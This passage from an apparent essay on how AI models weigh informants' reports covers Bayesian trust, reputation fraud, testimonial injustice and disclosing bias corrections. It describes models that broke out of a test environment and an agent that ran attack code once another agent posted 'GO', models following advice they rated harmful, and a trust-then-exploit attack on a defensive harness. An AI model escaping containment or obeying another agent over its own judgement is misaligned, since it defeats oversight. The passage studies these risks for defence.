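So the newer models can be strategically vague when prompted, but they were not vague unprompted. That is only mildly reassuring, because vagueness didn't help them in this experiment. The simulated listener learned to interpret each model's messages whatever form they took, and using the ranges usually made the model's own result worse. Each message was also a one-off, and the models never saw what the listener did with it, so although they behaved like the faulty thermometer, they had no opportunity to behave like the consultant.

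### Building up a record and spending it

In *A Theory of Credibility*, Sobel (1985) considers a listener who is unsure of a source's motives and can judge them only by what the source does. Even a source with bad intentions then benefits from being reliable for a while, and at some point it benefits from exploiting the trust it has gained.

Suppose one in five sellers on a website is a fraudster who delivers every small order and keeps the money on the first large one. One seller has delivered all 50 of its small orders. An assistant that estimates reliability by counting successes and failures, with one imaginary success and one imaginary failure added, would rate this seller 98% reliable. But a fraudster would have the same record as an honest seller, so the record has a likelihood ratio of 1 and the chance that this seller is a fraudster is still 20%. The expected loss on a large order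 of $10,000 is therefore $2,000, compared with about $200 if calculated from the 98% estimate.

The 50 deliveries have some value because they rule out careless sellers and impatient fraudsters, but they are weak evidence about large orders, where the seller's incentives are different. A record of small tasks may be a poor guide to large ones either because the work differs, as with an honest optimist, or because a strategic source intended the record to mislead.

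### Honest sources that avoid looking biased

Tracking bias can also distort what honest sources say. The economist Stephen Morris (2001), in *Political Correctness*, models an adviser who may share the listener's aims or may always push in one known direction. Suppose an assistant reads a review comparing two accounting programs, A and B, which are equally likely to be the better one. It thinks there is a 50% chance that A's maker has paid the reviewer. Honest reviewers judge correctly 75% of the time and report what they find, and paid ones always recommend A. Once the assistant learns which program was better, Bayes' rule gives these results:

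| Recommendation | Better program | Probability that the reviewer is honest |
|---|---|---|
| B | A or B | 100% |
| A | A | 43% |
| A | B | 20% |

An honest reviewer who recommends A loses trust even when she turns out to be right. If she cares enough about being heard next time, she will recommend B even when she thinks A is better. A recommendation of B is then weaker evidence about both the program and her honesty, and paid reviewers have less to gain by recommending A. Morris proves that if future advice matters enough compared with the present decision, the recommendations convey no information.

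A report against an informant's bias deserves extra weight when the informant is a scanner, but a person who knows this rule can go against her supposed bias to earn that weight. Chung and Harbaugh (2017) saw this in a laboratory experiment. When listeners didn't know whether an expert was biased, biased experts lied more, and unbiased experts tried to look unbiased by recommending the opposite of what a biased expert would favor.

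Tracking honesty also makes biased advisers more careful and helps to identify them. These benefits can be larger or smaller than the harm, so Morris doesn't conclude that listeners should stop tracking it. The problem arises largely because listeners suspect bias in one particular direction. If dishonest reviewers wanted the assistant to choose the worse program, whichever that was, an honest reviewer would lose nothing by telling the truth. The problem also disappears if the reviewer can prove what she observed, for instance by sharing her test results.

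Scoring sources on accuracy also gives them a reason to try to appear well informed. In *Professional Advice*, Ottaviani and Sørensen (1999) model experts with this motive. These experts can credibly convey which way the evidence points but not how strongly, and listeners are slow to learn how good the experts are.

### New names and false complaints

Everything so far assumes that a record belongs to one source and is true. A source with a bad record can often drop it by opening a new account. If an assistant gives unknown sellers 60% trust and a seller has fallen to 30%, the seller can double its trust just by registering under a new name. The assistant can remove this incentive by trusting newcomers no more than sellers with a bad record, but then it distrusts honest newcomers because of other people's fraud. Requiring a deposit or a verified business registration is more precise, although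 some honest sellers can't afford a deposit or don't have a registration.

A source can also damage a rival's record. Five false complaints against a seller with ten good deliveries lower the apparent success rate from 100% to 67%. A complaint is itself a report, sometimes from an informant with something to gain, so the assistant should not record it as an outcome without evidence such as a delivery receipt. It should also treat five complaints from connected accounts as roughly one. The drawback is that a true complaint counts for less until someone confirms it.

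### How easily models follow bad advice

Language models are often the listeners in such situations, and they can be easy to persuade. *Under the Influence* (Robinson, Sucholutsky et al., 2026) describes an incident in July 2026 in which OpenAI models broke out of a test environment and communicated through an improvised message board. One agent had reasoned that it should not attack outside systems. After another agent posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline, the first agent treated the post as authorisation and ran the code.

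Robinson and colleagues then tested six models, including Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.6 Terra and Gemini 3.6 Flash, on 24 tasks built mostly from real material. In four tasks, the model had to find a safe download among websites that spread viruses. In ten, it had to choose the best of four online listings, one of which was a scam. In the other ten, it had to choose which of four proposed code changes would fix a security flaw. GPT-5 played an adviser that knew the right answer and had hidden instructions either to help or to mislead.

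Without advice, the models solved 67–74% of the tasks on average. Helpful advice raised this by 19.9 percentage points, and malicious advice lowered it by 40.6. Models that did well alone did not resist bad advice significantly better. Opus 4.8 lost 75 points on the website tasks but only 10 on the code tasks, although there were only four website tasks, so a single failure has a large effect on the score.

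The researchers also asked the models to rate the action the adviser recommended, from −1 (harmful) to 1 (ideal). Ratings averaged −0.47 for malicious advice and 0.54 for helpful advice. The models could therefore usually tell good advice from bad, yet they often followed bad advice. Similarly, Kawada and Kellis's models adopted puzzle solutions they had rejected when acting as judges.

To make models act on what they can detect, Robinson and colleagues built a "vigilance harness", a program that splits the decision into separate queries. One query extracts the action the adviser recommends. Another rates that action, and a third chooses an action independently, both without seeing the advice. The harness turns the rating v into a new level of trust in the adviser:

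Bayesian trust = (1 + v) × trust / ((1 + v) × trust + (1 − v) × (1 − trust))

new trust = trust + 0.5 × |v| × (Bayesian trust − trust)

When the two actions differ, the harness follows the adviser only if its trust in the adviser exceeds the model's estimated success rate when acting alone. This method was compared with a simpler remedy, a warning in the prompt that the advice might be manipulative.

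| Change in tasks solved | Malicious adviser | Helpful adviser |
|---|---|---|
| Harness | +36.4 points | −17.2 points |
| Warning | +18.1 points | −15.6 points |

The harness mostly made models act as if they had no adviser. It removed most of the harm from malicious advice, but also most of the benefit from helpful advice. Models using it scored about 4 points below their unadvised score with a malicious adviser and 3 points above it with a helpful one.

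Under the formula, if trust starts at 0.5 and the model solves 70% of tasks alone, a single recommendation can override the model's own choice only with a rating above 0.89. Based on the average results, the harness is worth using if at least a third of advisers are malicious and all failures are equally bad. But installing a virus is worse than missing a bargain, so the real threshold is probably lower.

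Each adviser in the study kept the same aim throughout a task, so none tried to build up trust and then exploit it. The harness looks vulnerable to this tactic. After ten recommendations rated 0.5, trust reaches about 0.90. If the next is rated −0.5, trust falls only to 0.86, which is still above 0.7, and the harness follows advice it has rated as harmful.

### Defences and what they cost honest sources

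A source that knows which reports the assistant will check can be honest in those and lie in the rest. In Advani's data, agents rarely claimed false success in the one setting where the customer could see the result. If the assistant checks at random times, the source risks being caught in any false report. Suppose a padded quote earns the consultant $1,500 and the assistant checks one quote in ten. Cheating loses him money on average only if the penalty is more than nine times the gain, or $13,500. An assistant can seldom fine anybody, so its main penalty is to stop hiring him, and that works only if he can't return under another name.

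Checks also catch honest mistakes. If a consultant never pads his quotes but his errors have a standard deviation of two days, about 7% of his quotes will be at least three days too high. Judging him on his average over nine jobs almost removes this risk, but it takes longer to catch a cheat. Asking for the evidence behind a quote, such as a list of the work involved, is often fairer than punishing a bad outcome, and it lets the honest reviewer in Morris's model report truthfully. Independent information can help a listener check an expert, but *Cheap Talk With Two-Sided Private Information* (Moreno de Barreda, 2010) shows that it can also make the expert's reports less informative.

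To guard against the patient fraudster, an assistant should check more thoroughly when more money is at stake. A check is worthwhile if the chance of a false report times the loss exceeds the cost of checking. With a 20% chance of fraud, a $50 check makes sense for a $10,000 payment, where the expected loss is $2,000, but not for a $40 order, where it is $8. The assistant has to add up all the money it currently has at risk with one seller, or the seller can avoid checks by splitting a large order into small ones. The checks will also delay honest sellers, most of all on their most valuable orders.

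The assistant can also limit what it will do on the strength of any record. It might cap unverified orders at $500 however many deliveries went well, or refuse any action it rates as harmful however much it trusts the adviser. The second rule would close the gap in the harness and hinder honest advisers little, except when they are right and the assistant is wrong. The cap on orders has greater drawbacks. A supplier with twenty honest years gets the same limit as one with two. Sobel's fraudster behaves well for years only because there is something to gain at the end, so if a good record earns very little, sources have less reason to protect it.

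Hiding the exact correction is the weakest of these defences. If the consultant knows only that the assistant subtracts between zero and six days, three on average, he can add six. The bookings will vary more but still be three days too long on average. Secrecy helps only while sources underestimate the correction, and a source that sees the resulting bookings can soon work it out. The user can also allow for the correction to her own plans, by saying seven days when she wants ten in the calendar.

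Secrecy also hurts people who would have responded honestly. A consultant who has stopped padding his quotes cannot object to a deduction he doesn't know about, and he may lose work because the assistant books too few days for him to finish it.

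## Fairness to the people whose reports are adjusted

Suppose a consultant has stopped padding his quotes but loses work because an assistant still marks them down without his knowledge. He can complain that he told the truth and the assistant did not believe him, quite apart from whether his client's plan is accurate. An assistant that adjusts people's reports decides how much each person's word counts, and it can do this unjustly.

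### Testimonial injustice

Miranda Fricker (not Elizabeth Fricker, who wants hearers to monitor speakers) gives the standard account of this wrong in *Testimonial Injustice* (2007). She argues that hearers have a duty to match a speaker's credibility to the evidence that the speaker is telling the truth. A speaker who gets less credibility than the evidence supports suffers a credibility deficit, which is a testimonial injustice if prejudice caused it.

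Fricker's main example comes from Harper Lee's novel *To Kill a Mockingbird*. Tom Robinson, a Black man on trial in Alabama in 1935, could not have beaten the alleged victim, because her attacker led with his left fist and Robinson's left arm is disabled. The all-white jury disbelieves him anyway. Fricker calls such an injustice systematic, because the same prejudice also harms him at work, in politics and before the law. If a science journal's referees distrust everyone who uses a certain research method, that is also an injustice, but usually a more limited one.

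For Fricker, a mistake made without prejudice is not a testimonial injustice. In another of her examples, an ethicist looks a man up online, finds him listed under medical sciences, and gives his opinion on ethics too little weight. The man is in fact an ethicist who works in a medical department. Fricker sees no testimonial injustice here, even if the search was careless.

By this standard, adding three days to the user's ten-day estimate is just, since her own record supports it. Correction also gives her word more weight in the plan than discounting or ignoring it would. (Whether correction treats her as a gauge is a separate objection.)

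The same correction becomes unfair when it no longer matches the evidence about her. The assistant might apply her record on written reports to bug fixes, or correct her after two late tasks but a colleague only after eight. Fricker's definition covers such cases only if they result from prejudice, a condition that is awkward to apply to software. If a database confuses two users who share a name, the user who gets the wrong record loses as much as if prejudice had caused the error. It is therefore more useful for a developer to ask whether the credibility the assistant gives someone matches the evidence than whether anyone was prejudiced.

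### When the record is thin

The user can improve her record by estimating better, but she can't change her age or where she was born. These facts can still affect how the assistant corrects her reports if it uses shrinkage, which moves the estimate of her bias towards a group's average when her record has few reports.

Suppose a developer finds that users over 50 underestimate their tasks by four days on average, while younger users have no bias. The groups are equally large, and the variances are the same as before (4 for noise and 4 for differences between people in a group). An older and a younger user have identical records, with tasks that ran one day late on average:

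| Past tasks | Days added for the younger user | Days added for the older user | Cost of ignoring age |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 4 | 4 |
| 1 | 0.5 | 2.5 | 0.67 |
| 3 | 0.75 | 1.75 | 0.14 |
| 7 | 0.88 | 1.38 | 0.03 |

The last column shows how much the expected squared error, averaged over all users, rises if the assistant instead starts everyone from the common average of two days.

After one task, the assistant adds two more days for the older user than for the younger one, although both performed equally well. Ignoring age raises the expected squared error for new users from 8 to 12. After seven tasks, ignoring age barely reduces accuracy, so the developer can leave it out.

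For new users, the assistant can often base its initial adjustment on the type of task. The Treasury's adjustments, for example, depend on what officials are building rather than who they are. This is fairer, though not always neutral. If nearly everyone who does a type of work is a woman, adjusting for that work is close to adjusting for women.

### Whether accurate group evidence can wrong someone

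Philosophers disagree about whether it is wrong to judge a person by accurate statistics about their group. Much of the debate concerns an incident at the Cosmos Club in Washington. The historian John Hope Franklin was hosting a dinner there when a woman handed him her coat check ticket and told him to fetch her coat. Almost all the other Black men in the club were attendants, so her guess that he was one too seemed likely to be right.

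In *The rational impermissibility of accepting (some) racial generalizations*, Bolinger argues that the woman may have been entitled to think Franklin was probably an attendant, but not to take it for granted. Taking something for granted means no longer considering that it might be false. When the evidence is purely statistical, taking something for granted is reasonable only if the remaining doubt makes no difference to what one should do. Here the doubt mattered, since she could have waited a moment for someone in uniform.

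Bolinger points out that the same people suffer this kind of mistake repeatedly, even if a single instance may seem trivial. Strangers everywhere can see a person's race and draw the same conclusion from it, which limits that person's chances of being treated as someone with authority. Bolinger is more lenient when the mistake would be discovered before it did harm. For example, a guest who wants a drink may walk over to a man who looks like an attendant, if all attendants wear nameplates and the guest will check for one before speaking.

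In *What We Epistemically Owe To Each Other*, Basu goes further and argues that a belief can wrong someone even if it is true, well supported and never expressed. Basu suggests that people find Sherlock Holmes insulting because he looks at them as objects to study, predict and manage. Basu's earlier paper, *The wrongs of racist beliefs*, considers a "supposedly rational racist", whose beliefs fit the evidence because racism has shaped the society that the evidence describes.

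*A Tale of Two Doctrines* (Basu, 2021) distinguishes moral encroachment from doxastic wronging, which are easy to confuse. Moral encroachment is the claim that moral considerations affect whether a belief is justified, for instance by raising how much evidence it needs. Doxastic wronging is the claim that beliefs themselves can wrong people, because relationships consist partly of what people believe about each other.

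One of Basu's cases involves a belief based on a person's own history instead of a group's. Mark, who has a drinking problem, has been sober for eight months. He comes home with wine on his sleeve that someone else spilled, and his partner Maria concludes that he is drinking again. Basu thinks Maria owes him an apology, although the evidence was against him. If Basu is right, a person's record does not always excuse a belief about them. But she accepts that predicting people well can be a way of caring for them, and a user who asks for a realistic schedule has invited the assistant to predict her.

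Enoch and Spectre, in *There Is No Such Thing As Doxastic Wrongdoing*, reply that Mark would be hurt in much the same way if Maria's confidence that he was drinking rose from 10% to 80%. It is hard to argue that she should leave her confidence unchanged when she has relevant evidence. They also think that ordinary standards of evidence already rule out many of the offensive beliefs. Inferring "this person is probably staff" from "almost all non-white people here are staff" requires assuming that the person is typical of the group, which is usually hard to establish. On their view, people may owe each other something close to a duty about belief, such as a duty not to stop gathering evidence too soon.

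In *Evidentialism and Moral Encroachment*, Gardiner argues that statistics usually justify believing only that something is probably true. If 95% of the birds in an aviary are yellow and one has died, one should believe only that it was probably yellow. Gardiner also objects to demanding more evidence only for unflattering beliefs. A teacher who expects half the class to do better than average, but refuses to form any expectation about the other half, may be kind but isn't being rational.

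Bolinger's objection still applies to an assistant that works with probabilities. Such an assistant avoids treating "probably" as "certainly", but it still has to act, and its mistakes will still fall repeatedly on the same group. Both sides can agree, though, that the assistant should get more evidence when it is easy to get. Before adding four days because of a user's age, the assistant can ask how long her last similar task took compared with her estimate. In the table above, her answer halves the difference between the two users.

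### When models ignore the report

A developer might try to avoid the problem by training the model not to use attributes such as race. *Invisibilization as a Source of Probability Bias in Language Models* (Arnold, Calvo and colleagues, 2026) found that some models then disregard the person's report as well.

Their experiment was a game with two urns, one containing mostly red chips and the other mostly blue. The model had to judge which urn was in play. It saw one chip from that urn, and then a simulated participant drew another chip and reported its colour. These reports were true 80% of the time, but the model didn't know that and had to state how reliable it thought the participant was. If 70% of each urn's chips are its main colour and the model puts the reliability at q, a report of "red" favours the red urn by a likelihood ratio of

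(0.3 + 0.4q) / (0.7 − 0.4q)

At the true reliability of 0.8 the ratio is about 1.6. At 0.5 it is exactly 1, so the report counts for nothing.

The researchers varied only the description of the participant, using 22 descriptions that included "another participant", a left-handed participant and "a Black male professor". They tested six models, four of them at both low and high reasoning effort, for a total of ten configurations. They ran 30 sessions per description in each configuration, or 6,600 in all.

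Models often gave a reliability of exactly 0.5 but almost never a value slightly above it. They were apparently making a separate decision not to assess the participant, rather than trusting some participants a little less. The table shows how often they did this, and how reliable they considered the participants they did assess:

| Configuration | Black participants set aside | White participants set aside | Trust in Black participants when assessed | Trust in white participants when assessed |
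|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna, high effort | 46% | 9% | 0.85 | 0.81 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna, low effort | 34% | 13% | 0.84 | 0.81 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra, high effort | 30% | 33% | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra, low effort | 35% | 47% | 0.99 | 1.00 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 76% | 73% | 0.93 | 0.93 |
| Claude Sonnet 5, high effort | 39% | 29% | 0.78 | 0.76 |
| Claude Sonnet 5, low effort | 15% | 13% | 0.79 | 0.77 |
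| Claude Opus 5, high effort | 0% | 0% | 0.91 | 0.86 |
| Claude Opus 5, low effort | 0% | 0% | 0.92 | 0.89 |

The tenth configuration, Claude Fable 5.1, often gave no answer because a safety filter blocked the request. This happened in 66% of sessions with a Black participant and 41% with a white one.

Only Luna showed a large racial gap in set-aside reports. Terra set aside white participants' reports somewhat more often, Haiku and Sonnet showed no significant difference in the main comparison, and Opus assessed everyone. Luna's gap grew with reasoning effort.

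An audit could easily miss that Luna set aside Black participants' reports more often. If it looked only at participants whom Luna assessed, it would find that Black participants received slightly more trust. If it instead counted each set-aside report as 0.5, it would find that Luna's average trust at high effort was 0.69 for Black participants and 0.78 for white ones. Even this average can hide differences in how often Luna set reports aside. Luna set aside a Black male professor's report in 27% of sessions and a white male professor's in 10%, yet its average trust in both was 0.77.

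The models also reacted to particular words rather than to the groups those words name. In English, 65% of the explanations for setting aside a "Black" participant mentioned race. In Spanish, none did for "negro", but 70% did for "afrodescendiente".

Arnold and colleagues relate their finding to testimonial injustice, but they trace it to the attempt to correct for prejudice. In an interview, Fricker and Law discuss the most severe form of this injustice, in which a speaker's word doesn't register with the hearer at all. A report that the model sets to 0.5 is disregarded in the same way.

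Two obvious remedies made matters worse. When the researchers warned Luna, at low effort, that reports "are not always accurate", it set aside 72% of Black participants instead of 34%, and 37% of white participants instead of 13%. When they told it to treat the description as irrelevant, it set aside between 63% and 93% of each group, including participants with no description.

The researchers then had five configurations play repeated rounds in which a program scored the reliability they stated as a forecast. When the models never learned whether a report was true, scoring mostly made them set aside more reports, although Haiku set aside fewer. When they learned the truth after each of twelve rounds, most began cautious with everyone and raised their trust as the record grew. Luna's average rose from 0.51 to 0.76. Opus began with more trust in Black participants (0.90) than in white ones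 (0.82), and the two figures converged. According to the abstract, the racial gap fell below 0.02 by the last rounds in four of the five configurations, but the results section says all five.

The game's results are good evidence that models can judge people by their records when they have reliable ones. But the game gave the models the correct answer after every report, and few assistants in real use get that feedback.

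### How a record can be unfair

A record of outcomes will be unfair if the people who decide the outcomes are unfair. Suppose two employees report broken equipment and every report is true. Inspectors confirm 95% of the first employee's reports but only 70% of the second's, because they distrust him and look less carefully. In the record, the second employee appears to be wrong six times as often as the first. An assistant scored against these outcomes would learn the inspectors' prejudice.

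An accurate record of outcomes can also give a false impression of a person. If a manager always sends one employee's work back for an extra round of changes, her tasks will take longer, and the assistant is right to plan for that. But if the assistant notes that she "underestimates her work", it blames her for the manager's habit, and the note could hurt her if someone reads it when considering her for promotion.

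Distrust also leads to more checks, which can then seem to justify the distrust. Suppose two people each make mistakes in 10% of their expense claims, and the assistant checks 20 claims from the first and 80 from the second. It will find about two mistakes by the first person and eight by the second. Anyone who compares only these totals will conclude that the second person is four times as careless. The assistant can avoid this error by also recording the checks that found nothing wrong. If it distrusts someone so much that it stops using her reports, it may never collect the evidence that would clear her.

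Old errors can still affect how an assistant adjusts a person's reports after the person has stopped making those errors. If a user's first ten tasks each ran three days past her estimate and her next ten estimates are exactly right, a simple average will still show a bias of a day and a half. After 20 accurate estimates, the average will still be one day.

Finally, a note about a person can affect unrelated tasks. Dabas, Jeong and colleagues (2026), in *Memory-Induced Tool-Drift in LLM Agents*, tested this with 105 invented work tasks in fields such as healthcare, finance and law. They gave eight models memories of a user's private habits and looked at which settings the models chose when calling a software tool. In one example, the user liked to skim novels, and the model chose a quick check instead of a thorough one before merging a large product catalogue.

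With memories that reflected a trait such as impatience or thrift, the models made 38–83% of the critical settings worse, compared with 5–12% with neutral memories. Dabas and colleagues had refined the tasks to produce as much of this drift as possible, so the figures don't measure how often it happens in practice. The memories were also about preferences rather than reliability, but a note that someone is too optimistic about deadlines could plausibly affect other judgments in the same way, such as how an assistant treats her budget figures.

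Memory software sometimes made the problem harder to avoid by dropping the context and storing a private habit as a general instruction. Telling GPT-5.4 to ignore irrelevant memories reduced its share of worsened settings from 50% to 33%, still far above the 7% with neutral memories. A separate filter removed every misleading memory in the 105 tasks, but on 50 harder cases it kept only 61% of the relevant memories and let through 10% of the irrelevant ones.

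### Safeguards for stored records

The most direct protection against such leaks is to limit each record to one subject. A developer can store the user's bias as "written reports, 2.67 days too short, eight tasks" and let only the scheduling software read it. This should work better than telling a model to ignore the note, because the note can't affect a model that doesn't receive it. The drawback is that the assistant has to learn the user's bias separately for each subject, even if she is equally optimistic about all of them.

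Letting old records expire helps people who have changed. If the assistant keeps only the latest ten tasks, a user can replace her old record with ten accurate estimates. Ten tasks are also enough to measure her average error to within about 0.6 days, so little accuracy is lost. A person who makes few estimates needs a time limit as well, or her old errors will stay on file for years. But expiry also helps fraudsters, so evidence of deliberate deception may need to be kept longer than evidence of optimism.

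People who can see their records can catch mistakes that nobody else would notice, such as a colleague's late task listed under their name. Access also shows a dishonest source exactly how much the assistant subtracts from its reports, but this is a small drawback because such a source can usually work out the correction from its results.

A right to contest the record is harder to design, because an objection is another report from the same person. An optimist may have a good excuse for each of her eight late tasks. The assistant can handle this by recording the cause of each delay separately from the delay itself. If clients held up five of the eight tasks, the assistant should not record that she underestimates her work, but its next plan should still allow for slow clients. If an entry is about someone else's task, the assistant should delete it.

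These rights are of little use to people who don't know that a record exists. The user can open her settings, but a colleague whose emails the assistant reads can't. Developers would have to tell such people about their records or avoid keeping records on them. Developers can also run Arnold and colleagues' test on their own products by changing only the description of the person making a report and counting separately how often the assistant ignores the report.

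### Reports of pain

Suppose a user has told a health assistant about severe stomach pain ten times in two years, doctors have never found a cause, and she now reports it again. The doctors' failure to find a cause does not show that the pain was mild, even though her record looks like that of someone who exaggerates. Only she can feel the pain, so the assistant can't check how much it hurt.

Without ground truth, a group average would never lose its influence. In the example of the older and younger users, the gap narrowed as the assistant learned the outcomes. With pain, it would never learn any, so it would stay in the first row of that table. If a developer assumed that some group overstates its pain, no member could ever prove otherwise, and the assumption would rest on other people's opinions of the group. By Miranda Fricker's standard, the assistant has no evidence to justify giving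 the user less credibility about her pain, so it should take her word for it.

Her record does bear on another claim, that she has a dangerous illness. Suppose a patient with these symptoms normally has a 5% chance of one, and ten examinations without a finding lower this to 1%. If missing the illness would be 1,000 times as bad as an unnecessary examination, she should see a doctor whenever the chance is above about 0.1%. Both figures are above that, so her record doesn't change the advice, and by Bolinger's test the assistant may not assume that she is well. The true chance may also be higher than 1% if doctors who doubted her examined her less thoroughly.

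If missing the illness were only 50 times as bad, the threshold would be about 2%, and the record would be enough to change the decision to no further examination. The assistant should then ask what is different this time before it relies on the record. It can also compare her report with her earlier ones. If she usually rates her pain at four out of ten and now says eight, the change is a warning sign, whatever those numbers would mean for someone else.

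Other people understate their symptoms. When a man who once called a broken wrist "a bit sore" says that his chest feels uncomfortable, his record is a reason for more concern. A developer could let records raise the assistant's concern but never lower it. This would protect people whom doctors have wrongly doubted, but it would also send some patients for tests they don't need. A user with a known, recurring condition may prefer the assistant to remember that earlier attacks passed, and she and her doctor can agree in advance which symptoms should cause concern anyway.

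## Whether to tell the user about the bias

A patient can agree with her doctor on how an assistant should use her record only if she knows the assistant keeps one. The user with the ten-day task may not know about hers. The assistant expects her task to take 13.1 days. It can put 13 days in her plan without comment, put in 13 days and tell her why, or leave the plan at ten days and mention that her tasks usually run over.

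### The case for each policy

An assistant that silently corrects for a user's optimism gives her an accurate plan and takes none of her time. Weather services correct their models' known errors before they publish a forecast, and hardly anyone wants to read about each correction. A user planning 40 tasks at once may likewise not want to read 40 notes on her optimism.

Not telling the user about the bias is easier to defend when the 13 days are clearly the assistant's own forecast. If the assistant enters 13 under "your estimate", or tells her manager that she expects to need 13 days, it attributes to her an estimate she didn't make.

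If the assistant tells the user that it has corrected for her bias, the plan is the same as if it had corrected silently, but she can object. She may know that this task skips the usual review, or notice that her record includes a colleague's late task. Telling her takes a moment of her attention and sometimes starts an argument, in which a sycophantic assistant may back down even when its correction was sound.

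Leaving the figure unchanged and telling her about the pattern respects her judgement most. This works better when she gives an instruction than when she asks a question. If she asks how long the task will take, she wants the best available forecast, but if she says "block out ten days", she may have a reason for a tight schedule. However, she has to make the correction herself. If she reads the note and adds only one day, the expected squared error falls from 13 to 8, compared with 3 for the corrected plan.

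### Correcting the same bias twice

Silent correction can go wrong when the user has started to correct herself. Suppose she looked through her old timesheets, guessed that the new task would take seven days, and added three. Her ten-day estimate is now unbiased, and combining it with the assistant's own estimate of 14 days gives a plan of 11.2 days. An assistant that still applies the old correction plans 13.1 days, and its expected squared error is 6.0 instead of 2.8. She could have prevented this by mentioning that she had already adjusted her estimate, but she had no reason to because she didn't know about the assistant's correction.

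If one user in five has added such a margin, silent correction has an average squared error of 3.6. Telling users about the correction lowers this to 2.9 if they all answer accurately. This modest gain disappears if about one in five of the other users wrongly says she has already allowed for delays. The assistant can reduce that risk by asking each user for her first guess, before she added anything, because that question is harder to answer wrongly than a general one about margins.

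The next reader can also correct a figure that the assistant has already corrected. If the user forwards the 13-day plan to a manager who knows that her estimates run short, he may add three more days and tell the client 16. He would probably leave the plan alone if it gave both her ten days and the adjusted 13.

Keeping both her estimate and the corrected one also keeps the record of her bias accurate. Suppose the assistant stores only the corrected figure of 13 days, and the task takes 13. Her estimate will look accurate in the record, although it was three days short. After several such tasks, the assistant would conclude that her bias had gone, stop correcting for it, and again make plans that run late.

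### What the developers ask for

Much of Anthropic's guidance for Claude favours telling the user. If Claude is fixing one bug and notices others, it should point them out but not necessarily fix them. If the user wants a fix that Claude disagrees with, Claude can voice its concerns but should respect the user's wishes. Anthropic also asks Claude to interpret requests neither too literally nor too liberally. Someone who wants an essay to flow better probably doesn't want its content changed. Changing ten days to 13 without comment looks like the same kind of unwanted change.

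Other parts of the guidance favour correction. Anthropic wants Claude to consider the final goal behind a request, and a user who asks for a plan presumably wants one she can keep to. Anthropic also generally wants Claude to put ethics, including honesty, before helpfulness, so the assistant should not mislead her to keep the conversation smooth. Anthropic says people often see flattery as corrosive, and paternalism and moralising as disrespectful. By that standard, the assistant should neither praise the ten-day estimate nor lecture her about it.

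*An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* (29 October 2026) announced a new version of the Model Spec, in which OpenAI describes how it wants its models to behave. The new version includes a section on context, which covers past conversations, memories, files and tool results. According to KIberblick's *OpenAIs Model Spec regelt jetzt das Erinnern* (2026), a German article on that section, a model "should not use or mention context merely because it is available". It should weigh the benefit of using the context against the risk that the information is out of date, misleading or unsuitable for the audience. When a matter is unclear, sensitive or costly, the model should state its assumption or ask. For instance, an agent that pays bills automatically should check with the user if the payee's bank details have changed.

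These rules could allow silent correction. *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (Mowshowitz, 2026) summarises the section as asking the model to work such information in "silently or naturally" where possible, and a developer could read giving 13 days without explanation as doing this. However, *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (Newsroom America, 2026) reports that OpenAI wants models to be truthful about what they know, what they do and what they are uncertain about. A silent correction hides part of what the model did. The assistant would at least have to explain the correction if she asked, because the Spec requires full and accurate answers about how the model used context.

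A passage from OpenAI that Mowshowitz quotes supports telling the user about the bias. In it, OpenAI warns against a model that privately decides what somebody "really" wants. The model can point out consequences the user has overlooked, but it should not treat its prediction of what she would eventually decide as a decision she has already made.

*OpenAI、AIの行動指針「Model Spec」改定* (日本時事新聞, 2026), a Japanese news report, describes an example from the Spec in which a user who once asked the model not to let her order sweets on impulse now wants a lava cake. Under the Spec, both placing the order at once and flatly refusing are violations. The model should ask whether she intends an exception or would rather wait before deciding. An assistant could similarly ask whether the ten days are deliberately tight.

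But the user in that example had asked for restraint, while the user with the ten-day task never asked anyone to guard against her optimism. If she had told the assistant to add a margin to all her estimates, a quiet correction would carry out her wishes. Without that request, the correction rests on the assistant's inference. 日本時事新聞 reports that the Spec tells models to keep what a user said separate from what the model inferred, which is another reason to store both figures.

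The example is also about what a user wants, whereas the ten-day estimate is a factual claim that is probably wrong. She and the assistant both want a realistic date but disagree about what it is. None of these examples shows how strong a pattern in someone's past must be before the assistant brings it up. Mowshowitz complains more generally that many of the Spec's new examples have obvious answers and give little guidance on hard cases.

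OpenAI is clearer about tone. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values* that a model should not tell people what it thinks they want to hear, and 日本時事新聞 reports that it should not turn a request for help into an unwanted lecture. OpenAI concedes that its models do not yet fully follow the Spec, so developers need to test what a model does with a user's record.

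### Whether people act on a warning

Telling users about an informant's bias is useful only if they change their plans because of it. The closest evidence comes from experiments on conflicts of interest, in which an adviser reveals that he gains from giving biased advice. Cain, Loewenstein and Moore (2005), in *The Dirt on Coming Clean*, found that people generally discount such advice too little even after the disclosure.

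Researchers have also found that disclosing a conflict of interest can make the advice itself worse, so clients can end up worse off than if they had not been told. An adviser who has warned his client may feel morally free to exaggerate, and he has a strategic reason to exaggerate if he expects the client to discount his advice. *When Sunlight Fails to Disinfect* (2011), by the same researchers, examines both explanations in two further studies.

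Later research is divided. Deck and Tracy's *Keeping a Clean Reputation* reports an experiment in which agents told clients about the value of jars of coins. The agents had an interest in making one jar seem more valuable, but they also had reputations to protect. Deck and Tracy conclude that compulsory disclosure can make a conflict of interest worse, and may be unnecessary where agents compete for clients.

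Other experiments suggest that feedback, sanctions and social norms prevent the harm. In *Do Conflict of Interest Disclosures Facilitate Public Trust?*, Cain and Banker (2020) doubt that the favourable results apply outside the laboratory. They argue that disclosure works best in experiments that make it unrealistically clear that the adviser is lying on purpose. They think conflicts of interest remain dangerous in medicine even after disclosure, because bias there is often unintentional.

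The user's optimism is also unintentional, so she may underreact to a note that her estimates "tend to be optimistic". But an assistant with a record of her past estimates can be more specific than an adviser who discloses a commission. It can tell her that her tasks took three days longer than she estimated, on average, and give her a corrected figure. This is probably safer than leaving her to work out the correction.

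Warnings about AI may have a similar weakness. In Cheng and colleagues' experiments, the AI label reduced people's trust in a reply but not its influence on them. Language models can also notice a flaw in a source and still adopt its answer. An assistant that passes a biased report to another agent should therefore include the corrected figure with the warning.

The finding that disclosure can worsen advice is less of a concern when the assistant discloses someone else's bias. It becomes relevant when the biased source learns about the correction. A source with something to gain can then skew its reports further to offset the correction. If the source is an honest user, she might take less care over her estimates because she expects the assistant to fix them.

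### Telling a model its own bias

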